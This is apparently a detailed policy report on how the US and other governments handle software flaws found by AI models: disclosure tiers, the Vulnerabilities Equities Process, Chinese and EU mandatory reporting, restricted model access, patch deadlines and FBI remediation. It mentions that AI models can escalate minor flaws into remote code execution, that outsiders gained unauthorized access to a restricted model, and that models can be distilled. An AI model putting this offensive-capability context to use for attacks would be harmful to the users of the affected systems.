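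ONCD would write the rule with CAISI, the Treasury, the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the intelligence agencies. The NSA and Cyber Command break into foreign computers as part of their work, so they have reasons to keep a flaw secret. The members do not name CISA here, although they wanted it to lead on vulnerabilities in general. It could take part as one of the "other relevant agencies."

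### Why one rule may not fit

The members list six kinds of sensitive material. Each has a different audience, and secrecy stops being useful at a different time.

| Material | Who needs it early | When secrecy stops helping |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits | The maintainers and a few testers | When most users have patched |
| Proof-of-concept code | The maintainers, and firewall makers who test their rules against it | Soon after the patch, because attackers can work from the patch itself |
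| Chains of flaws | Every vendor with a flaw in the chain | When the last of those vendors has released a patch |
| Lists of products that depend on a component | Companies that ship the component, and their customers | Perhaps never, since the list also helps attackers with the next flaw |
| Evaluations of what a model can do | The developer, the agencies that test models, and defenders who plan ahead | When similar models are widely available |
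| Findings on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | A few specialists and the makers of safeguards | Perhaps never |

Secrecy about a software flaw can normally end once the vendor has released a patch and users have installed it. A dangerous biological design stays dangerous after publication because the human body can't be patched. Some flaws in biological safeguards are closer to software flaws because they can be at least partly fixed. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues showed in *Science* in 2025 that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that the software that screens DNA orders missed them. They privately told the companies and groups that make the software, and waited to publish until the makers had updated it. The updated tools still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work. The researchers left the riskiest data out of the paper, and a biosecurity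 nonprofit decides who may have it. This arrangement matches the House members' middle level, except that no date is set for making the data public.

A finding can also move between levels. Jay Gazlay, who manages vulnerability work at CISA, said in October that his team had used a frontier model to turn a fairly minor denial-of-service flaw into one that lets an attacker run code remotely, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. If an office had already cleared the minor flaw for wide sharing, it could not have taken the details back.

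Security teams already label sensitive messages using the Traffic Light Protocol. Red means only the named recipients may read a message. Amber lets them share it within their organizations and with clients who need it, green opens it to a wider professional community, and clear opens it to everyone. The labels have no legal force of their own, and they are lost when someone passes on the news in conversation.

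OpenAI's proposal after the PHP repair is more detailed than the letter. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes its five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and build a fix, and use frontier models to look for ways around it.
2. Organizations that protect many others get a head start. A Linux distributor might adapt the fix to an older release, and a security company might write firewall rules.
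3. The group brings in government agencies.
4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors, providers and operators.
5. After the patch is out, the group publishes guidance and helps people install it.

Whether an organization hears early depends on how many people it protects or how central its role is, how long it needs to prepare, and whether it can keep a secret. Each participant gets only what its job requires. A firewall maker might need an exploit to test its rules, while another defender might need only the traces that an attack leaves in network logs. The maintainers make the final decision, whereas the House members wanted ONCD to write a framework.

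Maintainers know the code best, but the two volunteers who run the hypothetical file library cannot judge whether 100 companies can keep a secret. If each company had a 1% chance of leaking, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be 14% with 15 companies and 63% with 100. A coordinator such as CISA could vet the companies and leave the maintainers a veto. OpenAI has asked for advice on this trade-off between early notice and the risk of leaks, and Zorz does not report that it has settled on a number.

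### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

At the restricted government level, agencies already use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to tell a vendor about a zero-day or keep it for intelligence, law enforcement or military use. An "equity" is an agency's interest in the outcome. The government kept the details of the process largely secret until 2017. By then, a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked NSA attack tools, which increased the demand for openness, according to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017). The White House then released a charter for the process, which The Washington Times (2017) described as the first public explanation of how the government makes these decisions.

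The White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) makes disclosure the default. An agency that wants to keep a flaw secret has to show a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it. Ten departments and agencies sit on the Equities Review Board: the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense, Commerce and the CIA. The NSA takes part through the Defense Department and runs the secretariat, which receives submissions and keeps records. A National Security Council official directs the process.

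A flaw can enter only if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. It then goes through these steps:

1. The agency that has the flaw sends the secretariat a description, a list of affected products and a recommendation to disclose or keep it.
2. The secretariat tells the other members within one business day. They have five business days to claim an interest and to agree or object.
3. If they disagree, specialists from the agencies have seven business days to look for a solution. Failing that, the board decides, by majority vote if necessary. It meets monthly, or sooner if it has to.
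4. An agency that loses can contest the decision within five business days, which sends the matter to the National Security Council.
5. If the decision is to disclose, an agency tells the vendor, where possible within seven business days. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders it every year.

The criteria begin with defense. Members ask how widely people use the product, what access an attacker would need, how much damage an attack could do, and how likely others are to find the flaw. They also ask whether the vendor would write a patch and whether users would install it. They weigh these concerns against the flaw's usefulness for intelligence or law enforcement, and ask whether another method would achieve the same result. They then consider the harm to relations with industry and other countries if the government's knowledge of the flaw became public.

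The board can also choose something between disclosure and secrecy. It can advise certain organizations on protecting themselves without describing the flaw, limit how agencies use the flaw, warn allied governments at a classified level, or alert the vendor indirectly. These options resemble the levels in the letter, but the board is deciding about flaws the government already holds in secret.

The exceptions are harder to assess because their categories are in a classified annex. Agreements with foreign or private partners can keep a flaw out of the normal review, as can some sensitive operations. The agency that holds such a flaw reports it to the head of the board, and the other members learn only the number of such flaws. A company that sells an exploit to an agency under a nondisclosure agreement might therefore prevent the full board from considering the underlying flaw.

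The secretariat writes an annual report with an unclassified summary, which the 2017 charter says the government "may" give to Congress. Congress later passed a law requiring annual reports to its intelligence committees. The first unclassified figures, which Senator Ron Wyden's office released in 2025, showed that the government had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023. Ten of these had gone through the process in earlier years, so agencies had apparently kept them for a time. The figures did not show how many flaws the government still held, so outsiders cannot tell whether disclosure is the usual result.

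### Whether a report to Gold Eagle can end up with spies

The VEP applies when a government employee finds a flaw. Flaws found by Gold Eagle's own staff, or by agencies using the models they receive for testing, would presumably have to go through the process unless the finders tell the vendor first. Under the order in the Federal Register, developers can give the government a covered frontier model up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The NSA's director decides which models qualify. The order mentions limits on the use of the models, but it does not stop agencies from keeping the software flaws they find, as Guariglia warned in June.

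It is less clear whether the process covers a flaw that a company reports to the government. The charter covers cases in which the government "obtains knowledge" of a flaw, which would seem to include reading a company's report. But it counts a flaw as publicly known once the vendor knows about it, so the answer may depend on whom the company tells first. If an AI company tells the library's two volunteers and then Gold Eagle, the flaw is outside the process. If it tells only Gold Eagle, and the staff take two weeks to check the report before contacting the volunteers, the flaw appears to meet the conditions for entry during those two weeks.

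An agency may still exploit a flaw that stays outside the VEP, but no board reviews the decision. An NSA employee who saw the report could, in principle, build an exploit and use it until the patch arrived. The 2015 Information Sharing Act offers some protection because it lets agencies use what companies share under it for only a few purposes, mainly defense. But lawyers could dispute whether a full vulnerability report qualifies, and the protection lasts only as long as the act does.

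The NSA both uses software flaws for spying and helps get them fixed. The Treasury must consult it, and the Department of War, which includes the NSA, helps to manage Gold Eagle, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. The NSA has also disclosed flaws before. In January 2020, it publicly took credit for reporting a serious error in how Windows checked digital certificates. None of this is evidence that it takes reports from Gold Eagle for spying. But neither the order nor the law firm's account of Gold Eagle mentions the VEP, so a company deciding whether to report a flaw has little information about how the government might use it.

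The administration could settle the question by publicly promising that every valid outside report will go to the vendor within a fixed time and that no agency will exploit the flaw first. The intelligence agencies would lose little, because a company that distrusts Gold Eagle can go directly to the vendor anyway.

### Thousands of cases

The board's procedure assumes a small number of flaws. In a 2016 talk, the Columbia University researcher Jason Healey estimated that the NSA's stockpile held dozens, according to Fortune's *Data Sheet* (2016). He based the estimate on interviews, public documents and budget information.

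Gazlay said Gold Eagle is preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases. Project Glasswing alone found more than 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to Bloomberg Opinion's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*. Most of these presumably went straight to vendors, but agencies with similar models could soon find large numbers themselves.

Suppose AI finds 100,000 flaws a year, and a specialist at each of the ten agencies takes ten minutes to decide whether the agency has an interest in each one. The reviews would take about 167,000 hours a year, the work of nearly 100 full-time staff. If the agencies disagreed about one flaw in 200, the board would have about 42 disputes to settle at each monthly meeting. A four-hour meeting would leave less than six minutes for each.

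Automatic disclosure would solve most of this. Vendors would hear of a flaw immediately unless an agency asked to hold it back, so the board would see only the disputed cases. The charter's presumption in favor of disclosure supports this change. Even undisputed flaws can now take 13 business days to reach the vendor. If AI raises the rate of rediscovery to ten times its historical level, as guessed earlier, the chance that someone else finds a flaw in that time is about 8%.

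The yearly review of flaws that agencies keep would also be too slow. At the historical rediscovery rate of 15% a year, a second party would find about one in seven of them before the next review. If rediscovery were ten times as fast, it would find four in five. *After the Flood* (Healey and Michael Daniel, 2026) argued in September that the surge in AI-found flaws requires the government to change how it retains them. Daniel oversaw the retention process as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, so the process's opponents are not the only ones calling for change.

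### Whether the government should keep any flaws

Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator who published the charter, defended keeping some flaws secret. He wrote that agencies need them against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked," as quoted in the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017). Agencies may have no easier way into the systems of a foreign military unit or a careful terrorist cell. Supporters of keeping flaws secret add that Russia and China will go on using the flaws they have even if the United States discloses its own. Letting police break into one suspect's phone through an existing flaw is also less dangerous to everyone else than making manufacturers build in a permanent back door.

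Critics answer that agencies cannot guarantee their tools will stay secret. The NSA reportedly used EternalBlue, its exploit for a flaw in Windows, for more than five years. After learning that someone had taken it, the agency warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April, and in May attackers used it to spread WannaCry, which disrupted hospitals across Britain. If the NSA had told Microsoft years earlier, far fewer machines would probably have been vulnerable. But the patch was two months old when WannaCry spread, so slow patching was also to blame.

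AI affects both arguments. If agencies can easily find new flaws with models, they lose less by disclosing an old one. Rediscovery, which Guariglia stressed in June, also shortens the useful life of a flaw they keep. At a rediscovery rate of 15% a year, someone else has an even chance of finding it within a little over four years. If the risk at any given moment were ten times as high, this would fall to about five months. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* reported in November that Anthropic was seeing more rediscovery as models improved. The company gave this as a reason to cut its disclosure window for serious flaws from 90 days to 30. Google's Project Zero also cited the growing risk that several parties find the same bug. The reported statements didn't include a rate, but both companies know how often their reports duplicate someone else's.

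If defenders use AI to fix most of the flaws in common software, those that remain will be rare, and intelligence agencies may value each one more. They could then press harder to keep flaws secret just as the public case for disclosure gets stronger. Most flaws also do little harm in practice. Daniel told AFP that attackers have historically exploited 5% or 6% of known flaws, according to Khaleej Times' *Tech debt coming due* (2026), and Bloomberg Opinion cites a Google figure of about 0.2% for the first half of 2026. The figures may differ partly because attackers have had much longer to exploit the older flaws.

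These low rates do not help the case for retention much, because an agency has little reason to keep a flaw that nobody would exploit. Agencies want flaws that work reliably against real targets, and so do other attackers. Retention is easiest to defend when there is a specific target and few Americans or allies use the affected product. An agency that wants to keep a flaw in a common web browser should have to make a much stronger case, and make it again every few weeks.

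### Three flaws

The letter's three levels work best for the flaw in the hypothetical file library. Hundreds of products contain the library, including hospital software, so an agency would find it very hard to justify keeping the flaw secret under the VEP criteria. The two volunteers would get the full report with the proof of concept. Once they had a patch to test, they or a coordinator would give it to Linux distributors and a few large product makers, and give firewall companies enough information to recognize a malicious file. The public would get the advisory and the patch together. The list of affected products is the most difficult part to handle, because hospitals need it on the day the patch is released, but publishing a complete list earlier would help attackers choose where to start. Each vendor could notify its own customers, so that no central list would be needed.

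A maker may refuse to patch a flaw in a home router it stopped supporting three years ago. A rule that keeps details private until there is a patch would then keep them private forever. The owners most need to know about the flaw, but nobody has a list of them. Attackers do use such devices. In January 2024, the Justice Department said that Chinese state hackers had taken over hundreds of small-office routers, mostly Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received security updates.

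For this flaw, the public should get the model number and clear advice to replace the router or switch off remote access. Vetted defenders and internet providers should get the details that help them spot an attack, and the exploit should stay private while many of the routers are still in use. Naming the model would give attackers a clue, but otherwise owners would keep using the router. Cybersecurity Dive suggests that Gold Eagle could tell people about patches that users write for unsupported software. This could work for an old open-source package, but few people can install homemade software on a router. OpenAI has also asked whether governments or operators should exploit a flaw to repair systems that they own or are authorized to manage but can no longer log in to. That would help an internet provider that had lost control of its own equipment, but would not permit it to enter a customer's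 router.

The last example is a planning program that a foreign company sells mainly to its country's army. No American hospital or bank uses the program. If an American agency discovered a flaw in it, the agency could plausibly keep the flaw secret under the VEP criteria. The board would still need to ask who else uses the program, because the company's other customers could include an allied army or a civilian airport. It would also need to ask where the faulty code came from. If the programmers had copied it from the invented file library, the same flaw would affect hospitals in the United States, and the agency should disclose it even if that meant losing access to the army's computers.

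The result should be different if an American AI company found the same flaw and sent it to Gold Eagle to have it fixed. If the government kept the flaw instead of having it fixed, other companies would have reason to stop reporting. A company that wants to help the intelligence agencies can offer them the flaw directly. Sorting findings by content alone would treat both cases the same, so the rule also needs to require a record of why the finder sent the flaw.

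### Mandatory reporting in China

The United States relies mainly on finders to report flaws voluntarily. China's rules, in effect since 1 September 2021, require a company that makes a network product to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it, even if there is no patch and no one has exploited the flaw. The ministry shares the information with the Ministry of Public Security and the national computer emergency team. The rules encourage independent researchers to report to the government but do not require it. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before the vendor has a fix, or give unpublished details to foreign organizations or individuals other than the product's maker.

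A Chinese phone maker that ships the hypothetical library would therefore have to tell the ministry about the missing length check within two days, possibly weeks before the volunteers had a patch. A Chinese researcher could tell the volunteers, because they make the library, but apparently could not ask CERT/CC in Pittsburgh to coordinate with the hundreds of other companies that ship it.

In late 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found the Log4j flaw and reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the code, as coordinated disclosure asks a finder to do. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the government. The penalty showed other Chinese companies that reporting a flaw to the software's maintainer was not enough.

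The evidence on how the state uses these reports is suggestive. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), an Atlantic Council report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, traced the information through government databases to organizations connected with the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. The agency therefore has an opportunity to use the flaws. Microsoft's 2022 *Digital Defense Report* said that an increase in zero-day attacks by Chinese groups "likely" reflected the first full year of the rules. Microsoft sees many attacks, but the increase could also have come from the groups improving their own research or buying more exploits. Nobody appears to have publicly traced a particular attack to a report required by the rules.

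### Mandatory reporting in the European Union

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers that sell in the EU to report a flaw, but only if attackers are already exploiting it. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the attacks, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or another remedy. The reports go through one platform to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The act also covers serious security incidents. Large manufacturers that fail to report can be fined.

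In October 2023, while lawmakers were negotiating the act, dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that it would give many government bodies a running list of unpatched flaws. They wanted a ban on using the reports for surveillance or attack. Under the final act, the national team that first receives a report can delay sharing it with other countries on security grounds, for example while the vendor works on a fix. In exceptional cases, ENISA at first receives only general information. These limits reduce the number of copies, but the experts' concern that intelligence agencies could use the reports remains reasonable wherever an incident response team works closely with such an agency.

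Attackers already know about the flaws that the EU rule covers, so reporting them reveals much less than reporting under the Chinese rules. An intelligence agency could still learn a new technique from a report, but defenders gain more because they are already under attack, which also makes the short deadline easier to justify. The duty is only about three months old, so it is too early to judge whether manufacturers comply or whether the reports lead to faster patches.

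The EU rule would produce few of the reports that Gold Eagle was built to handle. If attackers exploited 0.2% of the 129,000 Glasswing flaws, manufacturers would have to report about 260 of them. Rules like China's would cover nearly all 129,000, but would also put far more unpatched flaws within reach of the state's own hackers.

American vendors that sell in Europe already have to report exploited flaws to EU authorities. A US requirement to report only exploited flaws would therefore add little work for them, and CISA would learn of attacks as soon as European authorities do. Finders would still choose whether to report other flaws to Gold Eagle, and they have less reason to do so while the government has not publicly ruled out using their reports for spying.

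## Giving defenders access to the models and getting fixes installed

Reporting a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and the people who run the software install the fix. In their third and fifth requests, the House members ask for defenders to have access to strong models and for help with installing patches.

The third and fifth requests in the text from Rep. Latta's office favor different defenders. The third is about free or cheap access for open-source maintainers, nonprofit security groups and other suppliers of widely used software. The fifth gives priority to security engineers at large companies that make browsers, phones and networking products.

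### How restricted access works

Suppose one of the two volunteers who maintain the hypothetical file library applies to use a restricted model. The model's developer checks the applicant's identity and whether the project is real. The volunteer agrees to use the model only on certain targets, such as the library's own code, and to report its findings responsibly. The developer runs the model on its own machines, watches for misuse, and can close the account. The framework the House members requested would also cover the security of outside contractors' systems.

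Monitoring can't always distinguish an honest request from a criminal one, because both may ask the model to find a flaw in a program and prove that it is real. The developer therefore has to rely heavily on knowing who the user is. The developer's logs also become sensitive, since they may describe unfixed flaws.

Closing an account cuts off a user only while the developer controls the model. Anyone who steals the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run it without permission. A competitor can also "distill" a model by training another model on large numbers of its answers. The House members cite an April White House memorandum warning that organizations based mainly in China were doing this on an industrial scale.

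Developers have differed in how widely they grant access. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations at first. OpenAI said in April that it would extend its program, Trusted Access for Cyber, to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams.

### The disputes over Mythos Preview

On 19 April, Axios reported that the NSA was using Mythos Preview even though the Defense Department, its parent, had called Anthropic a supply chain risk. Two days later, Axios reported that CISA did not have Mythos Preview, although Anthropic had briefed the agency on what the model could do.

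In June, officials discussed making CISA the hub for Mythos scans across the government, according to Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026). On 10 June, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* that technology leaders at other agencies still had no clear direction from the White House on how to get or use the model. CISA got full access at about that time, nine weeks after Anthropic's announcement, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). It also lacked clear guidance.

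By July, CISA's Attack Surface Evaluation team was using Mythos to search federal code for flaws, according to a Reuters report relayed in *CISA Deploys Anthropic’s Mythos AI to Hunt Vulnerabilities in U.S. Government Code* (Paganini, 2026). Infostart's *Lecsapott a veszélyesnek ítélt AI az amerikai kormányzati rendszer gyenge pontjaira* (2026) reports that two of Reuters' sources said the team had already found many flaws. The sources did not say how much code the team had scanned or how serious the flaws were, so there is little evidence in these reports of how much federal systems benefited.

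Bloomberg reported in April that members of a private Discord channel devoted to unreleased AI models had gained access to Mythos without approval, according to CSO Online's *CISA last in line for access to Anthropic Mythos* (2026). The account came from one unnamed member of the group. The House members say the group got in through an outside vendor's systems and that nobody stole the model's weights. If the report is right, a developer has to vet its partners' contractors as well as its partners.

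*The Wall Street Journal* reported on 30 April that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give more organizations access. The House members asked for clear and consistent criteria for expanding, limiting or delaying access, but did not take a side.

A larger dispute followed in June, when Anthropic released a public version of the model with restrictions on cybersecurity use and the White House suddenly demanded that the company bar foreign users, according to Infostart. The demand led to a worldwide shutdown that ended around the start of July. Some defenders evidently lost access too, because Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* on 27 June that Anthropic was restoring it for selected organizations.

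The text of Executive Order 14409 in the Federal Register bars agencies from using its section on frontier models as authority to require licensing or preclearance. The administration may have relied on another power, but a company that needed government permission to restore customers' access was in much the same position as one that needed a license. Defenders who plan their work around a restricted model need to know who can withdraw it and on what grounds.

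### Wide or narrow access

Supporters of narrow access argue that each new user adds a risk of leaks, and that a model that finds flaws for a maintainer will also find them for an attacker. A short delay in widening access can be valuable if defenders use it to fix the most important software. The Discord report supports the concern about leaks, since outsiders apparently gained access even though it was limited to a small, selected group of partners.

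Supporters of wide access reply that restricting the models will delay attackers only briefly. Cable told the House subcommittee in June that models anyone can download were only months behind. Attackers who get such a model will look for software that the selected partners did not check. Supporters also argue that restricting access gives large companies a better tool than their smaller competitors have and lets a private developer decide whose code matters.

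The strongest objection to excluding foreigners is that they write much of the software Americans use. OpenBSD, where Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw, is based in Canada, and curl's lead developer lives in Sweden. A rule based on nationality would deny the model to some of the people best able to fix American systems.

The benefit of giving someone access to a model depends largely on whether that person can change the code. A rural hospital with a powerful model might find a missing length check in its scheduling program, but only the vendor can release a fix. Under section 2(c) of the executive order, CISA is to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get cybersecurity tools, including the most capable models "where appropriate." A model could help these organizations find forgotten machines or unsafe settings, but most would probably gain more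 from having a technician come to install patches.

The length of the head start also matters less than what defenders can finish during it. Suppose attackers will have a comparable model in six months, and the invented library contains 60 flaws that such a model can find. The two volunteers fix five a month, so half the flaws will remain when attackers get the model. Running the model twice as often would not change this, but paying for enough help to fix ten a month would get all 60 fixed in time.

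### What maintainers have received

Anthropic's original offer put far more money into using the model ($100 million in credits) than into people ($4 million for open-source security groups). A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000, so the credits would pay for at least 5,000 searches of that size. However, the credits were for the whole project, whose partners include some of the world's richest companies. The $4 million would employ 20 engineers for a year, assuming each costs $200,000.

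Some maintainers have received help without running a model themselves, as when Calif audited PHP as part of OpenAI's Patch the Planet program. Such an audit suits a small project better than a free account because someone else discards the false reports. The PHP team still had to write and test a difficult fix. Neither company appears to have published how many maintainers have received free access or how many flaws they have used it to fix.

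### Why a released patch is not a protected system

Even when attackers are known to be using a flaw, most organizations do not fix it everywhere. Verizon found that in 2025 organizations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalog of exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time for a full fix rose to 43 days. CISA officials quoted these figures in June, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Missing one machine may be enough to make a fix incomplete, but that machine may also be all an attacker needs.

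Owners have good reasons to test a patch before they install it. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, forcing hospitals to cancel appointments and airlines to cancel flights. Updating a pump controller is also harder than restarting an office laptop, because a water utility may have to switch to manual control during the update and may have only one employee who knows how.

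Old equipment is even harder to patch. A hospital scanner can stay in use for many years after support for its operating system ends, and the hospital often cannot change the scanner's software without the manufacturer. If the manufacturer no longer supports the scanner, the hospital can only disconnect it from the network or replace it.

The fix for a flaw in a shared library has to pass through several companies before the hospital can install it. Suppose the two volunteers release their patch on day 0. A company that sells a document toolkit containing the library needs ten days to ship a new version, and the maker of the scheduling program needs another 20 to adopt it. Until day 30, the hospital has no patch to install and may not know that it needs one. It then takes 14 days to test and install the patch, so it is safe on day 44. If it cut those 14 days to three, it would be safe on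 day 33.

The House members want CISA and the agencies responsible for each industry to help with patch testing, temporary protection and technical advice. But by May, CISA had lost about a third of its staff since the beginning of 2025, and the president's budget proposed cutting as many as 766 more jobs, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). CISA's acting director had told employees that the agency planned to hire again. Some states are also offering help. In August, California announced a program to support vulnerability detection, network hardening and incident response in state systems and critical infrastructure, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*.

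### The June directive

Section 2(c) of the executive order gave CISA 30 days to issue binding directives and guidance on defending civilian agencies. Eight days into that period, on 10 June, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which replaced directives from 2019 and 2021. The 2021 directive had given agencies 14 days to fix most newly exploited flaws, regardless of how much harm each could do.

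Under CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), an agency's deadline for installing a fix depends on whether the affected machine is publicly exposed, whether attackers are known to have exploited the vulnerability, whether an attack can be automated, and how much control an attacker would gain. CISA publishes its findings on the last three for every CVE record, so the agency only has to work out which of its machines are exposed.

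The four factors can combine in 16 ways. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) describes the deadlines that follow from them:

| Deadline | Examples |
|---|---|
| Three days, with a check for intruders | Attackers already use the flaw, and it gives total control |
| Three days | The machine is exposed, and an attacker can automate the attack and gain total control, but the flaw is not yet in the catalog |
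| 14 days | Most other flaws in the catalog |
| 60 days | The machine is not exposed, and an automated attack would give partial control |
| Next major upgrade | None of the four risk factors applies |

Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026) gives a simpler rule than Tenable's, with a three-day deadline for any flaw that meets at least three of the four criteria. The two accounts differ on an exploited flaw that gives attackers total control of an internal machine but is hard to exploit automatically. Tenable sells software for managing such deadlines, but its account is more detailed.

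The check for intruders is a useful addition because a patch closes the way in but does not remove someone already inside. An agency's deadline moves later if it takes a machine off the public internet, and earlier if CISA adds the flaw to the catalog.

Chris Butera, CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, told reporters that at one large agency only 1% of flaws had to be fixed within three days and about 60% could wait for the next upgrade. One agency is a small sample, and even at 1%, an agency with 100,000 unpatched flaws across its machines would have to fix 1,000 of them in three days. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalog, expected three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet them yet. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), by lawyers at Wiley Rein, called the deadlines "bordering on unrealistic."

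They also pointed out that CISA's guidance does not cover flaws that have no patch, or attacks that begin before a flaw enters the catalog. A flaw found by a model and still under embargo is therefore largely outside the directive. According to Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”*, CISA also acknowledges that the directive concentrates on machines at the edge of a network, because intruders inside usually rely on stolen passwords and weak settings, which patches do not fix.

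The directive binds only federal civilian agencies and excludes military, intelligence and other national security systems. It applies to hospitals run by the Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, but not to private hospitals. CISA encourages everyone else to adopt the same approach.

Even for agencies, the penalty for missing a deadline is unclear. CISA did not punish agencies that missed deadlines under the 2021 directive, according to SecurityWeek. But cloud companies could lose government certification. FedRAMP, the federal program that certifies cloud services for government use, said that it would revoke the certification of any service that still did not follow its new patching rules after 7 March 2027 (FedRAMP, 2026). It brought the start of those rules forward from June 2027 to 7 December 2026, when the new directive's timelines take effect. The rules could help private customers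 too, because many cloud companies run the same software for them as for the government.

The PHP flaws gave agencies some practice before the timelines became mandatory. In *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 27 October that agencies had to act by Thursday, 29 October. A three-day limit does little good if it starts several days late. This deadline fell eight days after the PHP project released its patches, and attackers had needed only hours.

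### Patches written by machines

AI can shorten the first part of this chain by writing patches as well as finding flaws. A typical system reproduces the crash caused by a flaw, drafts a change to the code, rebuilds the program, and checks that the crash is gone and the old tests still pass. The best-known trial was the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. Seven teams built systems that worked without human help on real open-source programs to which the organizers had added artificial flaws.

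In the final in August 2025, the systems together found 54 of the artificial flaws and patched 43, up from 22 found and 15 patched in the semifinal a year earlier. They submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. They also found 18 real flaws and produced 11 patches for real flaws. The lower ratio of patches to flaws found may mean that real flaws are harder to fix, but the numbers are too small to be confident.

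Two months later, Google DeepMind said its CodeMender system had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. Human researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it. These fixes are better evidence of practical use than a competition, because maintainers had to agree to the changes, but they are far fewer than the 1,500 flaws Anthropic had reported by May 2026.

Both results come from models older than Mythos Preview, so current systems can probably write more and better patches. Checking the patches is still difficult. A patch can stop a crash by refusing every file with a long name, including legitimate ones, or by hiding the error while leaving another way to trigger it. A maintainer who knows why the code works as it does may notice such flaws when automated tests miss them. A machine can do nearly all the work of adding a missing length check, but a repair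 like PHP's, which changed the engine itself, needs far more human judgment.

Automatic repair also does little to get fixes installed. Neither DARPA's competition nor CodeMender tested whether a hospital could install the repaired software without stopping its work.

### Operation Patchlight

For their third request, the House members cite *Operation Patchlight*, an August 2025 paper that Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wrote for the Institute for Progress. He argued that defenders could gain an advantage by using the most capable models first, and proposed an organized effort to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had comparable tools. The effort would depend on directing AI capacity and money toward code that many people rely on but few are paid to secure.

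Anthropic began a similar private effort, Project Glasswing, eight months later. A public effort could choose software by its importance to the country, whereas a company might favor the products of its partners and customers. It could also pay for repairs that aren't profitable for anyone. The House members added help with installing and checking patches, and research on updating old systems quickly and distributing fixes in bulk. Without these additions, a program could fix thousands of flaws in software while water plants kept running the old versions.

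The two senators' "grand challenge" would require participants to shorten the time until users are protected, which is a better measure of success than the number of flaws found. In the hospital example, a team that wrote the library's patch a week sooner would have saved seven days out of 44. A team that got the toolkit company and the scheduling vendor to release on the same day as the library would have saved 30.

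### Patching without the owner's consent

The House members' seventh request raises the question of "involuntary patching" in an emergency but does not define the term. It could mean that an agency orders an owner to install a patch, or that the government itself changes the owner's machine.

The FBI has come close to the second. In early 2021, hackers broke into many Microsoft Exchange email servers and left behind web shells, small programs that let them return and send commands. Hundreds were still on American servers weeks after Microsoft released a patch. In April, a federal court in Texas let the FBI enter the servers without first asking the owners. Agents copied each web shell as evidence, then sent a command through it that made the server delete it. The FBI tried to notify the owners afterward. It did not patch the servers or look for other malicious software, so an owner who did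 nothing more could be hacked again.

Later operations were similar. The FBI removed Chinese hackers' malicious code from the small-office routers mentioned earlier and blocked its connections to the hackers' other machines. Restarting a router undid the block and left the router open to reinfection unless its owner took further steps. In January 2025, the Justice Department said the FBI had removed a program called PlugX from about 4,200 American computers by sending the program its built-in command to delete itself.

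An operation announced in February 2024 went further. The FBI deleted malicious files from hundreds of home and small-office routers that Russian military intelligence had been using, and also changed the routers' firewall rules to block remote management. The change made it harder for the hackers to return, and owners could reverse it, but it did not repair the routers' software.

These cases show that courts will sometimes let the government alter private machines without the owners' consent. In each case, criminals or spies had already broken in, and the FBI mostly removed things the owners had never wanted. Involuntary patching would also reach machines that nobody had attacked, and would replace software that the owners depend on. Any harm from deleting a web shell would probably fall on the hacker, but a bad patch could stop a hospital's scheduling system, and someone would have to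 take responsibility for the damage.

The need for consent is less of an obstacle for many ordinary products. Phones and browsers already update themselves because their owners agreed to it in advance. A vendor that has tested a patch on its own product is also less likely than a government agency to break the product. Government action makes more sense for abandoned devices whose owners cannot be found. For those devices, a reversible step such as blocking remote access carries less risk than installing new software.

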